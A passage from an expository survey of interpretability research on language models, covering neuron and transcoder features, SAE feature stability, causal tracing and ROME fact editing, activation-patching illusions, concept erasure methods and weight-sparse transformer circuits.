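This result is consistent with the Jacobian test, which concerned late layers. The first few layers have few neuron features and many word pairs. But a feature for a pair isn't necessarily a part of the network. In the two-neuron layer, sparsity favoured a feature for "both" although the network handled a and b separately. A transcoder might learn a feature for "social security" for the same reason, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such pairs.

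They found a more promising case in a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder, which combines two to four neurons at a time, has features that respond only to red. On the tokens where such a feature is active, its neuron's activations form a separate cluster, so the feature seems to pick out one of the neuron's several uses.

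### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

A transcoder can replace an MLP, and so can a small selection of the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the strongest neuron activations at each token position, typically 32 to 128 per layer, and set the rest to zero. For both kinds of replacement, they measured the fraction of the MLP output's variance that the replacement failed to reproduce, and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

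At first, the pruned neurons did worse than the transcoders on both reconstruction and KL divergence. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average output, probably because that model rescales the MLP's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their reconstruction was still much worse. The same pattern appeared in the other models.

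This can happen because reconstruction error weights each direction of the output by its variance, and later layers may ignore some of the directions with the most variance. Suppose an MLP's output has a variance of 9 in a direction that later layers don't use and a variance of 1 in a direction that determines the prediction. A replacement that reproduces only the first direction explains 90% of the variance but ruins the prediction, while one that reproduces only the second explains 10% and leaves the prediction unchanged. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added further correction terms to the neurons, the reconstruction improved but the KL divergence did not. They infer that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

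The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear maps were trained partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas the transcoders were trained to reconstruct the MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders improved greatly when retrained on the model's final output, so briefly retraining these transcoders in the same way might bring them level with the neurons. The experiment does show that a few dozen neurons per layer, after a linear correction, are enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

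### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by studying single behaviours. Their main test used unfinished sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars", whose missing verb must agree with the subject. They paired each sentence with a version that switched the subject from plural to singular or the reverse. For each of four sentence patterns, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others. They measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms.

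To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues estimated how much each one contributes to that difference, using a method called RelP. RelP treats each nonlinear operation as if its scaling were fixed at its value for the current sentence, which makes the network linear. It then needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences. A neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient at that neuron.

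With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits, but RelP removed this difference. The circuit of about 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 in the model's 32 layers, was almost perfectly faithful and complete under mean ablation. RelP also worked better than integrated gradients when the researchers selected neurons without using the matched sentences. These tests ablated only MLP neurons and left attention intact, so they don't show that 200 neurons could perform the task alone.

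The second test asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. Researchers had previously used cross-layer transcoders to divide another model's handling of this question for Dallas into steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. In a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores on this question. They sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups that matched the earlier account. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

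One neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron's strength alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions. Researchers had expected this role to need a learned feature, not a single neuron. The six groups are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose 23 of the Texas circuit's 257 neurons for having descriptions that made sense and left the other 234 out of the groups. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

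### Why researchers had set neurons aside

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and automatic descriptions of learned features score better than descriptions of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest why neurons can still work well in circuits. They gave a language model ten passages for each of two components (neurons or transcoder features) and asked it which one another passage belonged to. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages covered the whole range of activations.

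A neuron may therefore have one clear use at high activation and a mixture of other uses at lower activation. Keeping only the strongest activations removes much of this mixture. Neuron features have a similar effect because they are active on only a third of the occasions. But weak activations can still influence the output, and Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong ones.

The circuit evidence against neurons was also weaker than it looked. Some comparisons used the MLP's output coordinates, and Arora and colleagues point out that a well-known study selected neurons by how active they were instead of how much they contributed. Learned features still have some advantages. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced influence through whole networks, Gemma Scope transcoder features accounted for more of it than equally small sets of neurons, though features from ordinary TopK transcoders did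 not.

### Features that recur between training runs

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule than many later studies to measure the overlap between SAE training runs. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 features in one SAE were shared with another SAE trained on the same data in the same order.

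Even across nine training runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and wider dictionaries reduced it. Features unique to one run had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a researcher would find meaningful.

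Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of features in GPT-2's residual stream reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. Word fragments came up more than three times as often in descriptions of the unstable features as in descriptions of the stable ones. With more data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

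The researchers had found that unstable features span much the same subspace in every run, and they used artificial data to show how this can happen. They built 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe activity within a plane about equally well, and each run found a different set. This mechanism is enough to produce unstable features, although it may not explain all of those in GPT-2.

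Feature stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. With an L1 penalty on activations instead of TopK, only 0.3% of the GPT-2 features were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. A more accurate SAE may therefore have less stable features.

The link between stability and neurons also holds outside transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of one Gemma MLP and used a looser threshold of 0.5 to decide which features matched a neuron. Of the features that matched, 83% recurred in the other SAE, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on MLP outputs, so neuron output directions might explain some of the features they found in more than one run.

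In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues showed that an SAE can find a recognizable counterpart to a feature well before it finds the same feature. The encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner in the reference SAE for 67% of features after 5 million tokens and 83% after 50 million, while only 2% and 29% passed the strict test. Features paired this way can still respond to different things. In one pair with very low similarity, the feature in the small-data SAE responded to the word "average" and its partner to mathematical formatting.

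This study compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not with different random seeds. In two of its three examples, the paired features also have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs that differed in both data and seed would probably agree even less.

### Convincing features in untrained networks

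A good description doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if it had appeared before.

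A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores for trained and random networks were somewhat easier to tell apart in the smallest models.

A random network can produce such features because it preserves structure in its input. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most of z equal to zero, then multiplying by any matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are nonzero. Each word starts with its own vector, so an SAE can still find a direction for that word several random layers later. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small models that random layers can make data look sparser than it was.

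Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores for descriptions aren't enough to establish that SAEs capture what a network learned in training. They don't conclude that SAEs capture none of it.

Recurrence across SAEs is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, descriptions again scored well, but the large group of stable features mostly disappeared. But recurrence isn't sufficient, because a feature like "both" in the two-neuron layer could recur in every SAE.

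### Reading a feature from the weights

Descriptions based on passages show when a feature is active, but not what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compared features with the language model's weights. They multiplied a feature's encoder direction by the vectors that represent input tokens to find which words would activate it. They multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits to find which next words it would make more likely. They also passed the decoder direction through the query and key matrices of the next attention layer to see whether the feature could change where the model attends.

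Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B gives high scores to "freezer", "ice", "cold" and related words. When they used output tokens, an average of 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified. These percentages depend on cutoffs set at the median of one layer, and the spelling test makes concepts whose words look different less likely to qualify. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it barely changed when they moved the cutoffs.

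In both Gemma models, semantic features were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate matrices for input and output tokens, features tied to input words were common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features tied to output words rose from almost none at the start to more than half of the last layer. Links to the next layer's attention were strongest in the middle of the models, where features are least likely to correspond to particular words.

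Liu and Deng tested their predictions by removing features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each semantic feature with a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position with about the same strength, but had no coherent set of output tokens. Depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature changed the logit more than removing the control in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for controls.

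Some effect was likely, because the residual stream carries a feature's direction straight to the output. The test shows that later layers don't cancel this effect, at least on the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Features without a coherent set of tokens could still have effects through attention or later MLPs, which a list of promoted tokens would not reveal.

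## Facts in language models: where patching finds them and where edits change them

Removing a part of a model tests whether the output depends on it. Rewriting the part so that the model does something new is a more demanding test. Research on factual recall has mostly not supported the assumption that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored. Many researchers had assumed this because, if a model keeps a fact in particular weights, changing those weights should change the fact.

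### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save its activations.
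2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the saved activations, and measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

This is activation patching in which the second input is a noisy copy of the first. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the outputs of MLPs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence.

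Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject and output stored facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

To test this account, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix W of a single MLP. They treated W as a lookup table that turns a key k (the neuron activations at the subject's last token) into a value Wk (what the MLP adds to the stream). Let k\* be the subject's average key over a range of contexts, and v\* a value that makes the model give the new answer, which ROME finds by gradient descent. The edit is

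W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C records how the neurons' activations vary together in ordinary text, and keeps the effect on other keys small. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*.

The edit therefore adds a rank-one matrix that reads the subject and writes the difference between the new value and the old one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this rank-one form can help identify which layer an editor changed. The added matrix has the same form as a parameter component but isn't one, because parameter components divide the weights a model already has.

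On a standard set of questions, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. But the formula produces v\* from k\* whatever W contains. It would work equally well in a layer that held nothing about the Space Needle, as long as the key distinguished the subject from other subjects and later layers responded to the new value.

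### Tracing hardly predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing by averaging over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of every layer's MLP and then applied ROME separately at nine layers.

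Hase and colleagues scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of a false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.92 scores 0.72/0.80, or 90%. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at a layer should score higher for facts with a strong trace there. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between trace strength and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. They also measured how well trace strength and the choice of layer each predict an edit's score across all the layers.

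| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Strength of the trace | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation between layers to predict, apart from the last layer being a poor choice. But the high scores are also a problem for the original argument, because many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and a related method usually edit.

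One possible explanation is that every layer holds a little of each fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. The trace still added only 0.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

They also tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. They used four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. Across all combinations, the trace added at most 3.2 points, on the noisy-subject task, which copies the conditions of tracing. It added at most 0.3 points for erasure, where the location of the stored fact ought to matter most. These harder tasks are better evidence than the first result because the choice of layer left much more variance unexplained in most of them. The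 main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

Hase and colleagues suggest that because layers add to a shared stream, an edit in one layer can override what several others have written. Many layers could store a fact, even if only some do. This fits the conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact, but it removes the reason for using a trace to choose the layer. Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better, on average, than at other tokens.

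### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give a more specific explanation, which starts from a weakness in activation patching. Suppose a hidden layer has two coordinates, c and d. c is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses it. d is 0 for every input, and the output equals d. So in normal use the output is always 0, whatever the property.

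Now we patch from an input with c = 1 into an input with c = −1, but only along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their positions along this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2. These positions differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the second activation, which gives (0, 1).

| What is patched into (−1, 0) | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
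| c alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch turns a difference in c, which the network ignores, into a value of d that never occurs in normal use. The output then changes as if the patched direction carried the property, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. One warning sign is that patching one direction within an activation changes the output, but patching the whole activation does not.

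In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. These dimensions can still carry information about the input, because the neurons get their input from the stream.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the task about Mary and John, where the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They trained one direction in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Then they removed the part of each direction that can't affect later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that doesn't affect the name movers'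 queries.

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction shows the warning sign, and most of its effect disappears without the part that nothing reads. The stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. The researchers also gave the MLP random weights, trained a new direction in it, and added the change produced by patching that direction to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger. The MLP direction therefore works because the MLP sits between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it, regardless of what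 the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of prompts, they trained a direction to change the model's answer when patched from one prompt into the other. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" should make the model answer "Rome". These patches often succeeded, but patching the whole MLP activation, or only the readable part of the direction, had almost no effect.

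### From a patch to a rank-one edit

Makelov and colleagues prove that any such patch has a matching rank-one edit. Let p be the neuron activations on the sentence they want to change, q those on the other sentence, and e the direction of the patch, with length one. The patch changes the MLP's output by

s = ((q − p)·e) We

Replacing W with W + s bᵀ changes the output on p by exactly the same amount, provided that b·p = 1.

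In the two-coordinate example, the output weights are (0, 1), s is 1, and b can be (−1, 0). The edited weights, (−1, 1), turn the activation (−1, 0) into an output of 1, just as the patch did. The edit makes the output depend on c, which the original network ignored. It also changes the output for (1, 0) from 0 to −1, and the example has too few dimensions to avoid this side effect. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and b can be chosen using ROME's own rule to disturb other activations as little as possible. The researchers' matching edits in GPT-2 XL changed facts about as often as the patches had.

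This explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The layer only needs some activity that identifies the subject, even if later layers don't use that activity, and an output direction that later layers respond to. The proof doesn't show that most ROME edits work this way, because it derives an edit from a patch, and ROME finds its new value by a different method.

### Is it an illusion?

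In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that these effects reflect how networks represent information across many neurons, and that a good explanation should not have to avoid every direction that later layers ignore. Atticus Geiger is also one of the developers of DAS.

To support this, Wu and colleagues examine a network that copies a number x through three hidden units, which take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit clearly carries the signal, but only part of its axis (0, 0, 1) affects the output, namely (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along this shorter vector, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching the third unit raises it to 5. The test would therefore reject the third unit, even though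 it is the right answer.

That result holds only if the vector isn't rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale it, and expect this to make the discrepancy worse. But along the rescaled vector the patch adds 4 and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. A bad direction also passes, because the network has only one output and every direction with any effect has the same readable part after rescaling. The example is too small to show whether the test works in a real MLP, where the output has hundreds of dimensions.

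Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of predictions. They regard this as a failure to find anything, because they have seen rates of around 85% in other work with DAS. A large percentage reduction in a preference may also mean little. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the preference halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues answer in their appendix that one MLP at one token can't be expected to reverse many predictions when four heads write the position signal and three others read it.

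Wu and colleagues also object that each factual direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the other answer, and would probably fail on any other pair. This is a good reason not to call it the place where the model stores locations. The objection doesn't strengthen the case for editing, however, because a ROME edit is also fitted to a single fact and could likewise change an answer without revealing a mechanism.

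Their own experiments agreed with the earlier ones on the main point. A direction in the stream after layer 8 transferred the position signal in about 70% of cases, and one in that layer's MLP in about 4%. None of the single attention heads they tried in layer 8 reversed any predictions. Heads 6 and 10 mattered most, but together they reached less than 20%. The signal may be spread over several heads, as previous-token attention is in VPD's small model. A single head could also carry much of the signal but be too weak to reverse a prediction.

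### Locating memorized text and erasing concepts

One way to test localization without relying on an edit's success is to put information in a known place and see whether a method finds it. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) does this with its INJ benchmark. Its DEL benchmark instead tests whether removing the neurons that a method identifies makes a model forget text it has memorized. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarizes the results as showing that the methods can find neurons that contribute to memorization, but that removing those neurons often damages the memory of other passages too. The neurons necessary for a memory are therefore not always specific to it.

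Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to get around this by using features to choose which part of each neuron to edit. Their method, PISCES, uses an SAE trained on MLP outputs to split each neuron's column of weights in the output matrix into features, instead of splitting activations.

To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, the researchers look for features whose directions promote words related to it, and check the candidates by hand. They find the neurons whose columns contain those features most strongly, set the unwanted features in each column to negative values, and rebuild the column. They leave the other neurons unchanged because every reconstruction introduces a small error. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, with each accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

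| Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Related topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| RMU (fine-tuning towards random activations) | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| ELM (fine-tuning) | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| MEMIT (editing individual facts) | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |

PISCES erased concepts about as well as ELM, with a small difference that is within the margin of error, but it did much less damage to related topics. This selectivity is better evidence of where the knowledge is stored than a rewritten answer would be, because an edit in an arbitrary place would probably also damage knowledge of similar books. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that models edited with PISCES recovered less of the erased knowledge after further training on the concept.

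Some of the knowledge is outside the MLPs. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) edited the vectors that represent input tokens. Its method, EMBER, splits these vectors into directions shared by small groups of tokens and subtracts the directions related to a concept. It changed the vectors of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept. On multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts, it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 45.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Adding noise to the same tokens' vectors left accuracy at 76.9%, so the choice of direction mattered as well as the choice of tokens.

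The benefit was larger when the researchers retrained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. Llama's accuracy returned to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, which edit only the MLPs, but reached only 35% when Suslik and colleagues edited both the MLPs and the token vectors. A model could learn some answers from the paragraphs, but that wouldn't explain why editing the token vectors made so much difference. The results were less clear when models had to write their own answers. Adding EMBER to the earlier method CRISP raised Llama's accuracy on the erased concepts from 4.8% to 10.8%, but preserved more of its knowledge of related topics.

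These results matter for weight decompositions too. VPD didn't divide its model's token vectors, so its components would miss any knowledge stored there.

Even an accurate location may change during fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning methods find the weight matrices that matter for a task and train only those, which assumes that the same matrices will keep mattering. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this assumption by fine-tuning all the parameters of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and tracing the circuits at 20 points in each of ten passes through the data. The connections that mattered for a task changed substantially, even when the model was already good at the task. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLPs.

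The researchers argue that freezing the other matrices can prevent a mechanism from moving to where training would otherwise take it. They also think that locating weights before an update has seemed useful mainly because it was tested on factual tasks, which rely on the more stable MLPs. Their measure records changes in the effects of patching, so it may count a change in a backup route as a change in the mechanism. Still, their results give a reason to distinguish the place where a model does something now from the best place to train it to do something else.

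### Editing through parameter components

A parameter component can be edited more directly because its reading and writing directions are already separate. In the third layer of their small model, Bushnaq and colleagues found six VPD components in the MLP's output matrix that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the writing direction of one component so that the model would predict "o", which completes a surprised face. The component's response to emoticons is negative, so they pointed the new direction away from "o" to make its contribution to "o" positive.

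They compared this manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by learning a low-rank matrix to add to its existing weights. They trained LoRAs to predict "o" after the same characters and leave other predictions unchanged. They then measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and across the whole dataset. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused less disruption than the manual edit near emoticons, but more across the dataset. One trained on 947 examples caused less disruption on both measures.

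The LoRA's training examples also came from the decomposition, since the researchers chose passages in which the component was causally important. This makes the comparison less one-sided than it looks. The researchers suggest that editing through components could be most useful where labelled examples are hard to get.

The edit is mainly evidence for the component's reading direction, which seems to distinguish an emoticon's colon from other colons. It doesn't test the original writing direction, because the researchers replaced it. The other five components were still in place, and the new output only had to outweigh theirs.

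One of the VPD researchers later tried a more restricted edit on the same model, changing only the strength of existing components to destroy its ability to predict German text without harming its English. The first attempt adjusted 16 components related to German. It worked, but it often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. According to the automatic labels, most of the components responded to foreign languages in general, which may explain the wider damage.

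The researcher then kept only the component whose label mentioned German and no other language. This component belongs to the value matrix in the last attention layer, and the edit multiplied it by a single number. Training that number on about four German tokens made the model's predictions of German no better than uniform guessing, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRAs applied to all the matrices needed 32 tokens to do the same. The edit barely affected French and Spanish, although nothing in the training protected them. It did make the model worse at Italian, and a closer look suggested that the component also responds to Italian.

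A LoRA restricted to the same value matrix, which serves as a control, needed more German text than the single number did and still damaged the other three languages. Choosing the right matrix therefore wasn't enough, and the component seems to isolate something more specific within it. The small amount of training data is less impressive because VPD had already processed a great deal of German while finding the components. The experiment also didn't include an edit based on SAE features, so it can't show that weight components are better than SAE features for this purpose. Edits through weight components also aren't always this selective, as Cao and colleagues found when they deleted ASPD components.

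The most effective multiplier was negative, so the edit reversed the component instead of removing it. Greatly amplifying the component also ruined the model's German, though with more damage to English. Since both changes broke the model's German, they show that later computation is sensitive to the component on German text, but they don't show that the model's knowledge of German is stored there.

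### What an edit can establish

Hase and colleagues point out that getting the expected change from editing a suspected location doesn't tell researchers whether the change required that location or whether another would have worked better. A successful edit shows that the location receives enough information to respond in the right cases, and that later layers respond to what it writes. Both can be true of a location that had no role in the original behaviour, as with the MLP that Makelov and colleagues filled with random weights.

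An edit is better evidence of location if the same kind of edit fails elsewhere, as the restricted LoRA did when it affected every other language too, or if it removes one piece of knowledge and preserves its close neighbours. Removing the part from the unedited model separately tests what the model was already using. That test can miss a mechanism when there is a second copy or when later layers compensate.

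Causal tracing and editing can therefore point to different layers for the same fact. A trace that peaks at layer 18 of GPT-J shows that restoring activations there best recovers the original answer. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that changing that layer's weights can make the model give a new answer, but the old one may still be stored in layer 18's weights.

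## Transformers trained with sparse parts, and what single weights mean

Ordinary networks mix many computations in the same neurons and weights, which is one reason ablation, features and weights pick out different parts. Researchers can train a network with less room for this mixing, called superposition, by allowing only a few nonzero weights or active neurons. If the three methods pick out the same parts in such a network, superposition is a likely cause of their disagreement in ordinary ones.

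### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations inside each block to be nonzero.

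Weight sparsity makes the coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, candidates for parts. An ordinary model's stream has no special axes, but a weight-sparse model's does, because rotating it would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

The team wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. They defined a node as one neuron, one channel that a block reads or writes, or one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit for a task, they trained a mask that keeps or removes each node, with a penalty for every node it keeps. They fixed each removed node at its mean activation over the training text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, or about 86% probability on the right token.

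At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were both sufficient and necessary, since the model still did the task when every other node was fixed at its mean, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. The factor of 16 may exaggerate the difference, because the dense model's channels are arbitrary axes and its circuits might be smaller in other coordinates.

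Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of their capacity. Reducing the number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, whereas widening the model while keeping that number fixed improved both. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits clear beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

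### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quote. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a quote is there. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is almost constant, so the last token attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which determines the closing quote.

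Here ablation, features and parameters pick out nearly the same parts. Each neuron tracks one property, as a good feature would. Removing the circuit damages the behaviour, and a few weights show what each neuron reads and writes. The neurons and attention channels in the circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine the circuit uses. Running an SAE or a parameter decomposition on the same model would test the agreement more directly.

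Harder tasks produced messier circuits. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. The main channels in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The simplified account also leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. In complex tasks, Gao and colleagues often found a concept spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

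The account of the bracket circuit did lead to a useful prediction. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. A long nested list should therefore cause the model to close only one bracket. This happened in both the pruned and complete models, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

### Small circuits that don't match the model

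*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several of the circuits did not describe what the full model was doing.

One test used a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, so a small circuit can produce a behaviour that the model never learned. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

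In other circuits, pruning changed what some parts did. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned one. The pruned circuit still worked because the values it kept were large only at names. Another node identified questions only after pruning.

Drori also used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied only on the second rule. In 100 pruning runs on mixed-gender sentences, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits failed completely on same-gender sentences.

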